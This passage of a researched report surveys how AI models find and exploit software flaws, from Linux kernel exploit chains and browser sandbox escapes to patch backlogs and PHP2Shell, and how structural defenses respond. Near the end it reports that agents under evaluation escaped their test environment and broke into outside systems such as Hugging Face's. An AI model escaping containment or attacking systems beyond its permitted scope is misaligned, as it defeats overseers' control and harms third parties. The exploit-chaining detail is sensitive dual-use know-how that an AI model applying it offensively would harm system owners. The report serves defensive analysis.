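Linux had more of these defenses in place. In April Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote exploit. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered defenses.

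The model did better when it started with an ordinary account on the machine. In nearly a dozen cases it combined two, three or four flaws to gain full control. Typically one flaw let it read memory it should not see, which defeated address randomization, and another let it write to the right place. One way around randomization required no memory error, because the kernel exposed an address to ordinary programs by design.

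Linux also checks data that the kernel copies out to ordinary programs and blocks copies of most internal records, but it has to allow copies from some kinds of memory. Mythos Preview started with a known flaw that leaked one byte at a time, read only from the permitted kinds of memory, and then used a second known flaw to take control. This took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Carlini and colleagues say such work has usually taken a skilled researcher days to weeks per flaw.

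The April result no longer held by late October. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), published on 27 October, describes five attacks by an unreleased research model. One runs an attacker's code on a Linux machine over the network, without any action by the victim. It exploits a flaw that lets one processor core free memory while another is still reading it. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект зламав ядро Linux менш ніж за годину без участі людини* (2026), the attack took about 48 minutes to get past address randomization and five more to run a command with full control.

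The US vulnerability database rated this flaw 9.8 out of 10, while Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, rated it 5.9 because the attacker has to win a race between processor cores, which makes the attack much harder. The ratings differ partly in how much weight they give this difficulty, and a machine's ability to retry the race for an hour is a reason to give it less weight. The demonstration used servers with an optional networking feature called MPTCP, according to The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026), although the flaw itself is in more general code. InternetUA knew of no real attacks that used the flaw.

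### Why more flaws make barriers weaker

An attacker can get past a hard barrier with one more flaw of the right kind, so the barrier's strength depends on how easily an attacker can find one. If a search finds on average *m* usable flaws of each kind, the chance that it finds at least one of a given kind is 1 − exp(−*m*). If an attack needs flaws of three different kinds, and finding one kind doesn't change the chance of finding the others, the chance of finding all three is that chance cubed.

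| Usable flaws of each kind, on average | Chance when the attack needs one kind | Chance when it needs three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63% | 25% |
| 3 | 95% | 86% |

When flaws are scarce, the two extra barriers make success about 110 times less likely. With thirty times as many flaws, they reduce the chance of success by only about a tenth. Ptacek expected agents to get through stacked layers of isolation, and the commenter staticassertion doubted it. Each could be right about different software, depending on how many flaws a search finds at each layer.

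The calculation can overstate the protection, because a single design error can open several layers at once. It can also understate it, because it assumes that the attacker can try everything unnoticed. Failed attempts often crash the target, and on a monitored system a crash may end the attack.

### Sandboxes in browsers

Firefox runs each website's code in a sandboxed process, so an attacker usually needs more than one serious flaw to take over the browser. Several researchers had escaped the sandbox by tampering with JavaScript prototypes in Firefox's privileged main process. Prototypes are shared templates from which objects inherit properties, so changing one changes the behaviour of every object built on it. Instead of fixing each case separately, Mozilla froze the prototypes by default. Mozilla found in its logs that models later searching for escapes had tried this route many times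 and that the frozen prototypes had stopped them.

The models did find other ways out of the sandbox. Mozilla let them rewrite the code inside it, to imitate an attacker who had already taken over the sandboxed process. One flaw let a hijacked process send any image to the main process as desktop wallpaper. The main process would decode the image, so an attacker with a second flaw, in an image decoder, could then escape. Another flaw was in RLBox, an inner sandbox that confines third-party libraries. Its check on values leaving the sandbox had a gap. In both cases the isolation itself worked, and the error was in the code that passes data across the boundary, which every useful sandbox needs.

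Attackers can also combine flaws to break through the defenses of complete browsers. By April, Mythos Preview had found and exploited flaws in every major browser, and Anthropic's researchers helped turn one result into a web page that could write to the operating system's kernel. TECH+'s *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) reports that the October model combined four flaws to run code outside Chrome's sandbox in a research setting, and that nobody has confirmed its use in real attacks. Ticong's *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (2026) reports that the model also built attacks on Safari and Windows and extracted files from a locked Pixel 9 phone.

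A sandbox still made attacks harder in these cases, because the attacker needed several flaws instead of one, and fixing any one of them breaks the exploit chain.

### Removing a whole class of flaw

The frozen prototypes worked because they left no flaws of that kind to find, however long a model searched. Memory-safe languages apply the same idea more widely. Rust, for example, checks that a program stays inside the memory it reserved and does not use memory after releasing it, so the FreeBSD overflow could not happen in ordinary Rust code.

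The share of Android vulnerabilities that were memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. Lbath and colleagues graded fifteen mitigations by how well the evidence supports them and rated only this one as strong. An increase in other vulnerabilities would not explain a change this large. If the number of other vulnerabilities stayed the same, memory errors fell by at least 92%. If it doubled, they still fell by at least 84%.

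The evidence mostly concerns new code. Google could leave much of Android's old C and C++ code in place because flaws in it were surfacing less often over time. Automated search threatens this approach, because old, severe flaws surfaced far more often in 2026. An owner can have agents translate the old code, as someone did with curl, but the translation lacks any fixes made to the original in the meantime.

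Memory-safe languages also let programmers bypass their protections. In Rust, a programmer can mark a passage as "unsafe" and handle memory directly, which some programs cannot avoid. A virtual machine monitor, which keeps a cloud provider's customers apart on one computer, has to exchange raw memory addresses with the hardware. Mythos Preview found a flaw in an unsafe passage of one such monitor, which is written in a memory-safe language and used by businesses. A hostile customer could use the flaw to write outside the permitted memory on the host. The model could not turn this into a working exploit, though crashing the host would be easy. The unsafe passages are at least marked, so a reviewer knows where to look.

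Other kinds of flaw need different rules. Gaynor's team ended SQL injection in an old program with one safe query function, and Gaynor points to web frameworks that do something similar for cross-site scripting. Django, for example, automatically neutralizes any text that a program inserts into a page. Gaynor estimates that fixes of this kind would work for the top three causes of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited in 2025, and for six of the top ten.

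Teams already behind on repairs object that they have no time for large technical changes. Gaynor answers that it is worth responding somewhat more slowly to individual reports for a while. Gaynor considers a reported flaw most useful as proof of a gap in a team's tools, which the team should then close. The case for this advice gets stronger as search gets cheaper, because a rule that covers every query also covers the vulnerable ones an attacker's model would have found next. Such a rule does not help with errors specific to one program, such as a wrong decision about which customers may see an invoice.

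### Limiting what an attacker can do afterwards

Niels Provos, whose own code contained the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, starts from the assumption that attackers will find something. Provos recommends security invariants, rules that machines enforce everywhere and that block a step of an attack without anyone having to make a decision at the time. The three main ones are:

- hardware keys for logging in, which prove that the user holds a particular device and so make a stolen password useless;
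- a block on outgoing network connections from production servers except to approved destinations;
- a list of approved programs, with the machine refusing to run any other.

Google introduced hardware keys around 2010 and has reported no successful password-phishing attack on an employee since. The second rule would have greatly limited what attackers gained in December 2021 from attacking log4j, a widely used logging library, even on unpatched servers. According to Provos, every break-in that mattered relied on the hijacked server fetching more software from outside.

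In an analysis of published breaches, Provos estimates that the three rules together would have impeded, though not necessarily prevented, about 65% of them. The attackers in those breaches were not trying to get around the rules. An attacker who controls a server could try to send data through an approved destination, and the software that enforces the rules may have flaws. But easier search for vulnerabilities helps attackers with the first step of an intrusion, and these rules apply to later steps.

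Provos proposes two more rules. One gives support staff access only to the records attached to a current request, so a hijacked account exposes one customer instead of all of them. The other is to use memory tagging, in which the processor labels each reserved block of memory and stops a program that uses the wrong label. Arm's version, which Google ships on Pixel phones, has sixteen possible labels. If labels are random, a stray access has a one in sixteen chance of matching, and eleven tries give an attacker about an even chance of at least one match. Most failed tries would stop the program, so tagging is good at revealing attacks but poor at preventing them where programs restart automatically and nobody looks at the crashes.

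### Proving that code is safe

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every input the specification covers, instead of searching for flaws. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step. The method has taken too much work for most software. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the work for seL4, a very small operating-system kernel, at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. At that rate, verifying curl's 185,000 lines would take about 425 person-years.

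Language models suit proof writing because their mistakes do little harm. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs, made with the company Theorem, about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers used existing OSS-Fuzz targets as specifications. For 239 of them, Claude proved that the program would finish on any input below 64 megabytes without a crash, memory error or failed internal check (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026)). The proofs run to about 180 million lines, and writing them exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего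 ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

Such a proof gives much stronger assurance than years of fuzzing the same target. FFmpeg's sixteen-year-old flaw takes 65,536 slices to trigger, and an input limit of 64 megabytes leaves about a thousand bytes for each, so a proof of the decoder with that limit could not succeed until the flaw was fixed. A proof of libxml2 with the same limit would miss the error that appears only above two gigabytes.

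Like the targets they start from, the proofs also cannot rule out errors in code the targets don't reach, or errors that cause no crash or failed check. Claude proved them for code compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few servers or phones use, and running on a model of Linux. Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for this defense as weak because it comes from one vendor's report.

A more demanding specification defines a program's correct output. Anthropic's researchers also had Claude prove that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard. Microsoft has done the same for two algorithms in SymCrypt, the cryptographic library that Windows uses. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that agents write the proofs while people review how the standard was translated into formal statements. People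 need to review the translation because a proof checker cannot check whether a specification matches what its author meant.

### Where verified programs fail

A test of another zlib program, lean-zip, shows where the remaining flaws tend to be. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip in the proof language Lean and proved it correct. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes had a Claude agent attack it with fuzzers and other tools, after removing the proofs and documentation so that the agent would not give up on code it knew to be verified.

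The agent ran about 106 million tests in roughly 19 hours and found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program runs on and every proof assumes is correct. A request for a very large amount of memory made a calculation wrap around to a small number, much as TCP's numbers did in OpenBSD, so the runtime reserved too little memory. The agent also found a way to crash the archive reader, which nobody had verified.

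One of lean-zip's main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. A program that never changed its input would also satisfy this theorem. The theorem does not cover files that lean-zip did not create, which are the ones an attacker would send.

Earlier verified systems also failed mainly in their unverified parts. kirancodes cites a 2011 study of CompCert, a verified compiler, which found errors in the unproved front end and none in the verified optimizer. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 study of verified distributed systems in which most failures came from the unverified interfaces.

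This still helps a defender, because the attacker has to search a small, known remainder instead of the whole program, and the owner can assign people and models to that part. For a program the size of the Linux kernel, the remainder would be enormous. astrangeattractor, in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, suggests starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines and planning from the start how users will adopt the verified versions.

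Ordinary auditing gives less assurance even for small, valuable code. Axiom, a formal verification company, describes a flaw in Orchard, a private-payment system for the cryptocurrency Zcash. The flaw went undetected through four years of testing and audits until a researcher used one of Anthropic's models to examine the code.

### Problems that are supposed to be hard

Microsoft's proofs show that its code carries out an encryption algorithm correctly, but they cannot show that the algorithm is hard to break. Cryptography relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and for most of them nobody has proved that a quick solution is impossible.

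Cryptography resists trial and error better than any other defense. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. If each guess took a thousandth of the computation, the effect would be about the same as shortening the key by ten bits. The defender could cancel that by adding ten bits, so the serious danger is that an attacker finds a better method than guessing.

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that in September 2026 engineers working with AI agents raised the public factoring record from 829 bits to 862 and then, sixteen days later, to 896. The agents made existing software run on graphics processors and used idle machines, so the gain came mostly from engineering. By the standard formula for the best public factoring method, a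 1,024-bit number takes roughly 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number about 35 billion times as much. Organizations with large data centres could therefore factor a 1,024-bit number, but 2,048 bits, a common size today, is out of reach of this method.

Models have also started to find new methods. inferencedraft reports in *Formal Verification* that Claude helped find an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and found one on the encryption standard AES by itself, each for roughly $100,000 in model fees. Cryptographers call any improvement on the best known method an "attack", even if it would still take far too long to run, so these fees are not what it would cost to read someone's messages.

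On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is very hard, and the newest encryption standards rely on problems of this type to withstand quantum computers. One paper gives a much faster quantum algorithm for certain lattices with extra structure. The other three strengthen the case for some lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers concluded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the quantum attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advises organizations to keep moving to the new standards. NIST, which issues them, said on 3 December that it remained confident in them.

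The older systems may be at greater risk. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use led US officials to urge a faster switch away from it, though they saw no immediate and widespread threat.

Cryptographic software can also fail when the underlying mathematics is sound. Carlini and colleagues found errors in widely used libraries that would let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt messages. All were coding mistakes, the kind of error Microsoft's proofs are meant to rule out.

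### Tests against language models

Lbath and colleagues found no source that had tested any of their fifteen mitigations against an attacker using a language model, so their grades describe how well each mitigation has worked in general. They call evidence strong if independent or repeated measurements show better security in real use, moderate if someone other than a vendor measured any effect on real software, and weak otherwise.

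| Defense | Best measured result | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Memory errors fell from 76% to under 20% of Android's vulnerabilities | Strong |
| Removing reachable code | Tailoring a Linux kernel to its task removed 50–85% of the code open to attack | Moderate |
| Separating components | Reports of one type of Chrome flaw fell from nine to two in six months after each site got its own process | Moderate |
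| Formal verification with models | No-crash proofs for 239 fuzz targets | Weak |
| Running several versions of a program and comparing them | Three versions written by models gave 43% of the benefit of truly independent ones | Weak |
| Least privilege | None | Weak |

Running several versions scored low because models tend to make similar mistakes, just as they tend to find similar flaws.

AISI has since come closer to a direct test with its Zero Energy simulation. Two OpenAI models succeeded there, which reflects badly on the simulation's security controls as a whole but doesn't show which control hindered the attackers most. The lean-zip experiment and Mozilla's logs are more specific. In both, the defense held where it applied, though each covers only one program.

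Measuring a defense's effect directly would require the same model to attack the same software with only that defense switched on and then off, on an equal budget. Carlini and colleagues' Firefox test could serve as the run without a sandbox, since its target had none.

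## Whether repairs keep pace and attacks have followed

Structural defenses limit the damage from a program's remaining flaws, but most owners still depend on someone fixing each flaw and on users installing the fix before an attacker exploits the flaw. Automated tools have made finding flaws much faster, but people still do much of the work that follows.

### From a finding to a fix

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software, according to the company's dashboard. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of them, and Anthropic had reported 1,862 of those to maintainers. It had sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without outside review. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports (71%), and Anthropic knew of fixes for 629 (12%).

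More than 4,000 confirmed flaws had not been reported to maintainers. Some may have duplicated earlier reports, but Anthropic says that it and the firms also lacked the capacity to report everything they had confirmed. In May, Anthropic had already said that the bottleneck was the human capacity to check, report and patch flaws. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

Reports have since grown much faster than fixes. On 22 May, Anthropic's dashboard showed 1,596 reports and 97 fixes. Over the next 164 days, the company sent 3,491 more reports and learned of 532 more fixes, or about six and a half reports for each fix. At that rate of fixing, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 reports still open in November, if every one needed a fix.

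Lbath and colleagues compared the share of reports that maintainers fixed across several programs. (They divide Anthropic's 5,087 reports slightly differently from the dashboard.)

| Program | Kind of report | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep | Selected finds by Google's AI agent | 87 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Selected finds by Google's researchers | 376 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Automatic, with a file that reproduces the failure | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
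| FuzzingBrain | Selected finds by an AI Cyber Challenge system | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, 2019–2023 | Automatic, to Linux kernel developers | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Anthropic, firm-reviewed | Bulk, confirmed by an outside firm | 1,871 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet (Trail of Bits) | Bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| XBOW | Bulk, through HackerOne | 1,060 | 12% |
| Anthropic, direct | Bulk, without outside review | 3,216 | 5% |

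These shares are not strictly comparable, partly because maintainers had different amounts of time to fix the bugs. The OSS-Fuzz and syzbot figures count only fixes made within 90 days. Big Sleep's figure covers everything on its public tracker up to October 2026, so some of those reports were probably many months old. Many of Anthropic's direct reports were probably only weeks old, because in October the company opened a service that scans projects on request.

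The reports also differ in quality. Anthropic warns that its direct reports may include false ones, which need no fix. XBOW's reports include many duplicates. Big Sleep sent few reports, so its team could choose them carefully.

Anthropic's two sets of figures allow a rough correction for the age of the reports. Even if all 629 known fixes were for the 1,596 reports sent by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those reports after more than five months, far below OSS-Fuzz's 71% in three months. The 26% for syzbot dates from before language models did this work, so kernel developers were already leaving most automatic reports open for at least 90 days.

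Counts of fixes are unreliable. By 21 July VulnCheck had found only 27 patches among 1,611 AI-discovered flaws with a 90-day disclosure deadline, although Anthropic alone had counted 97 patches for its own finds by May. Public trackers therefore probably miss many fixes. Anthropic's ledger may also credit its reports with fixes they didn't cause, since VulnCheck noticed several entries where the patch seems to have come out before the report. In June Schneier complained that maintainers had patched almost none of Anthropic's finds, and found something "fishy" in the data. The patched share has since doubled from 6% to 12%, but most reports remain open.

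### How long a fix takes

Among flaws that get fixed, the time from report to fix has hardly changed since 2016. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. The median time to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but that figure covers only six weeks and 28 fixes.

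Chrome's developers became a little faster at fixing vulnerabilities reported by outsiders, taking a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When the report named an AI system as the finder, they took 16 to 26 days.

The median repair time can hold steady while the backlog grows, because it covers only the flaws that vendors fixed. Suppose a vendor can fix 100 flaws a quarter, always takes the most serious ones, and needs 100 days for each. If reports rise from 100 to 500 a quarter, the median stays at 100 days while 400 more flaws go unfixed each quarter. The Zero Day Initiative's figures are good evidence that vendors have not slowed down on the flaws they choose to fix, but they provide little evidence about the rest.

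### The maintainer's inbox

The curl project has received both good and bad AI reports. In July 2025 Stenberg published a post called *Death by a thousand slops* about the invalid reports that people were generating with language models. The maintainers had to read about twenty reports for each real vulnerability in 2025. In January 2026 Stenberg announced that the project would end its bug bounty, which had paid people for reports.

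By October 2026 Stenberg was describing a high volume of high-quality reports, according to Lbath and colleagues. The developers of the encryption library wolfSSL confirmed 97% of the reports in one set. Better reports are good for curl's users but give its maintainers more work, because a true report takes longer to handle than a false one. If dismissing a false report takes an hour and fixing a real flaw takes ten, then 100 reports take 145 hours when 5% are true and 550 hours when half are.

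That helps explain why curl's maintainers needed a month without vulnerability reports in July 2026, after the reports had improved. In October Stenberg argued for handling curl's minor vulnerabilities publicly, which would avoid the extra steps that secrecy requires.

Another approach is to filter findings before they reach maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports and sent them privately to six open-source projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the projects received at most one finding in twenty. The discarded findings may not all have been false, since a filter can also drop duplicates and trivial bugs. Filtering also moved the work of checking findings from the maintainers to someone at GitHub or Microsoft.

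### Patches written by machines

Models could help maintainers more by writing the fixes. By October 2025 Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. OpenAI's Defense Factory, a pipeline that writes and ships fixes for partner organizations, went much further. Lbath and colleagues report that its partners rolled back 0.53% of the fixes.

People roll back a patch when it visibly breaks something, so a patch that breaks nothing but leaves another route to the flaw open stays in place. Rollbacks are therefore a better measure of whether a patch is safe to install than of whether it works. In tests on the AI Cyber Challenge's flaws, human reviewers rejected 38% of the patches that had passed every automatic check. This figure and the rollback figure can both be right, although the agent in those tests ran on a much older model.

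Human programmers also write incomplete fixes. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 study of 4,080 human-written security fixes, in which about 7% failed to remove the vulnerability fully. A fair test of machine-written patches would compare their failure rate with that figure, using the same kind of careful review.

Maintainers' decisions are better evidence than rollbacks because maintainers read the code and have to support it afterward. They merged 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet. They also merged every kernel patch submitted from PortGPT, an open-source agent, but PortGPT had the easier job of adapting existing fixes to older versions of Linux.

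Researchers at the password-manager company 1Password were more critical. Their study, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches Are Often F.L.A.W.E.D.* ("fix-like artifacts with embedded defects"), appeared in August 2026. They revised it in November, and the new title limits the claim to complex, novel vulnerabilities. That limit fits the other evidence. Many security fixes add a missing length check, such as FreeBSD's, and a model can copy the pattern. With a flaw like OpenBSD's, which depended on three separate pieces of code, a model has more ways to fix the symptom without fixing the cause.

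Software could also check the patches. On a benchmark of real fixes, a language model's judgments of patches matched a careful human reader's 85% of the time. At that rate, a team that relied on the model alone would get about one decision in seven wrong, so people still have to review patches for important code.

### From a fix to an installed update

A released fix protects only the people who install it. One study that Lbath and colleagues cite found that a patch for client software could take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines in a company. Automatic updates help, with silent updates patching half of 8.4 million vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual ones. Even so, Verizon reports that organizations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack in 2025.

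Installing updates faster risks breaking software. A study of automated security updates to the outside libraries that programs rely on found that projects accepted 65% of them and that 3% broke the build, meaning the program would no longer compile or pass its tests. Those failures do fairly little harm because programmers see them before release. An update to a running server can fail while customers are using it, so administrators often test it for days or weeks first, and attackers can exploit the unpatched flaw during that time.

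### What a public fix gives away

Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, but this used to take a long time. The WannaCry worm of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. A 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 disclosed flaws.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, measured how much Anthropic's models shorten the time needed to turn a security fix into an exploit. They gave the models 18 recent security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Claude Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the fixed flaws, the first in about 12 minutes and 13 of them within 40 minutes. It built working exploits for eight in roughly 12 hours. The first exploit took just under an hour and would have been ready 18 days before Mozilla released the fixed browser. Claude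 Opus 4.8 built two exploits.

Windows is harder, because Microsoft does not publish its source code. Given 21 patches to the Windows kernel, Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the 21 flaws they fixed within six hours, for about $2,200 in model fees. It built eight complete exploits for $15,700 in all, and each gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. None of the other models completed one. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those.

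Xiao and colleagues use Microsoft's managed update service as an example of fast patching. The service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices and forces a restart on day 11.

The study's results overstate the danger in some ways. The Firefox target was the JavaScript engine alone, without the browser's sandbox, and the Windows flaws help only an attacker who already has an account on the machine. Xiao and colleagues also point out that a real attack campaign requires finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. But writing exploits used to be the step that the fewest people were qualified to do.

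Epoch AI's later test used a complete browser and a model that anyone can download. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 attack each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each came out. It succeeded against all six, and each time visiting a web page was enough for the attacker to read files on the visitor's computer. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the model never refused.

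Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including the cost of building a realistic test environment, so an attacker starting from nothing would pay more than $1,000 for the first success. The public fix was also not enough to attack the most recent versions. The model needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October. About $100,000 spent on Chrome produced no successful attack, but Ament and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

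Mozilla and Google now release browser updates every week. If fixes become public at random times during the week and each ships in the next release, an attacker who needs 48 hours can finish before the release for 71% of fixes. An attacker who needs 12 hours can finish in time for 93%. Ament and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship them.

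Unpublished flaws may not stay secret for long either. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose agents found one from only a rough idea of what it was about. That is one person's experience, but it suggests that even a vague warning to users can start a search for the flaw.

### PHP2Shell

The usual way to keep such flaws secret is an embargo, in which everyone who knows about a flaw agrees to say nothing until a fixed date. In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, together called PHP2Shell, tested this practice. They could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites, according to a newsletter quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). Because the flaws were in PHP itself, a site could be vulnerable even if its own code had no errors.

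Researchers at Wiz, Calif and OpenAI all reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, according to The Hacker News. At the rediscovery rates measured in 2017, the chance of even one more party finding a flaw in that time would be about 0.7% to 2.5%. This is one case involving a famous target, so it doesn't establish a new rate, but it does show that an embargo can now depend on several groups keeping the same flaw secret.

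The embargo failed before the patches' scheduled release on 21 October. On 17 October, one of Amazon's honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks, recorded an attempt to use the flaws. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of them. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that details leaked on 20 October. Several apparently separate attackers then attacked Amazon's honeypots in the early hours of 21 October, before PHP published its fixes that afternoon.

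Chainguard, which supplies software packages, had shipped the fixes to its customers before the embargo ended. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of exploitation justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports do not hold up and that shipping early was the wrong decision. Amazon's record of 17 October partly supports Lorenc, but Amazon says it is unclear whether any of the early attempts would have worked on a real system.

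*PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes a worldwide rush to install the updates, during which some owners took their sites offline until they could update. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attack attempts multiplied soon after the patches came out and that many servers ran outdated versions of PHP.

The damage so far seems smaller than people feared. Wiz saw only a limited number of attempts in the following week. Steve Bagley, a computer scientist quoted on Tsai's page, explains that the attack has to reach the same slot on a server several times in a row, which is easy on a test machine but hard on a busy site. But honeypot data confirmed on 24 October that an attacker had run code on a server. The security company Dream also found traces of an apparently Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers by combining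 PHP2Shell with a flaw in the operating system.

Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small team of maintainers knew of the bug before it became public, and that knowledge of it went back two years. Finding the flaw was therefore not the limiting step in this case, and better embargoes would not have solved the whole problem.

### Attacks on record

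The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that reliable evidence shows attackers have used. Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from a flaw's CVE record to its listing there was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Each year, 24% to 30% of the entries were listed on or before the day of the CVE record, with no trend. In 2026, public exploit code appeared a median of five days after the record, later than the median of one to two days from 2020 to 2025.

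The 2026 figure for attacks covers only CVE records published by mid-July, because each flaw needed 90 days to have a chance of being added to the catalogue. The steady median is therefore reasonable evidence about the first months after Mythos Preview, but not about the period since the end of August, when a similar model became available for anyone to download.

A median also changes little when only a minority of attacks change. If attackers with AI tools made one in ten of the listed attacks immediate and left the rest alone, the new median would equal the old 44th percentile. When the median is only a few days, that shift would be too small to notice.

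Mandiant's figures seem to conflict with CISA's. Mandiant's mean time from a patch to the first observed attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025, with negative numbers indicating attacks before the patch. The mean can be negative even when most attacks follow the patch. For example, if attackers use four flaws two days after their patches and a fifth 43 days before its patch, the mean is minus seven days and the median is plus two.

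AI also cannot explain most of the fall Mandiant reported, which happened by 2023, before language models were finding vulnerabilities in real software. The trend may reflect more zero-day attacks or better detection of them.

Figures from Rapid7, another security company, show that attacks were becoming faster and more numerous before the surge of 2026. CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing in CISA's catalogue fell from 8.5 to 5.0 days. Confirmed exploitation of new high and critical flaws roughly doubled, from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. The 5.0-day median is within the range that Lbath and colleagues found. The earlier 8.5-day median is above it, possibly because they left out flaws that took more than 90 days to reach the catalogue.

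VulnCheck counted 495 vulnerabilities for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. That is equal to 1.4% of the number of new CVE records, down from 1.9% a year earlier. The percentage fell mostly because the number of new records grew. If the 2025 records were spread evenly through the year, 1.9% of the half-year total is roughly 450, so the number of newly exploited vulnerabilities probably rose slightly.

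VulnCheck also found evidence of attacks on 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities that AI tools had discovered, or 1.3%, and considers this a strong signal that AI discovery has not led to a wave of AI-driven attacks. That conclusion is too strong, because the figure covers only flaws that people found with AI and then published, mostly so that maintainers could fix them. It excludes flaws that attackers find with AI. The 1.3% does suggest that published AI-discovered flaws are about as attractive to attackers as other flaws, although with only 14 cases the true share could be from 0.7% to 2.2%.

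### Intrusions that used AI

Attackers have used language models. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign run largely by its own model. In September 2026, Gambit Security reported that autonomous agents were breaking into hundreds of online shops for about $25 each. In a case Lawfare describes, the attacker typed vague, unskilled requests, and the model looked for exposed services, wrote the exploit code and collected the data. The attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both well behind the strongest models by then, and Lawfare argues that a model running on the attacker's own computer would now do as well.

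Cheap attacks on many targets can be just as sophisticated. An exploit that costs $1,000 to build adds only $5 to the cost of attacking each of 200 sites.

AI agents have also attacked real systems without an attacker directing them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating used an unknown vulnerability to leave their test environment. Over days to weeks, they found and exploited flaws in several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face and METR, an independent evaluator, confirmed this.

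These cases show that models can carry out intrusions, but according to Lbath and colleagues, no source yet attributes a measurable share of all intrusions to them. Investigators usually see what an intruder did on the network but seldom what produced the commands, so AI's share would be hard to measure even if it were large.

### Why the attack figures have not moved

Defenders may have kept up with the extra findings. The number of CVE records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold in 2026, while the number from third parties, such as researchers and bounty programs, rose 1.6-fold. From 2019 to 2025, the number that vendors and projects issued grew at most 1.3-fold a year. Mozilla, Google and Microsoft shipped many times more fixes for their own code than before, and Chrome's developers fixed AI reports faster than others. The companies with the most users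 apparently got to many flaws before attackers did.

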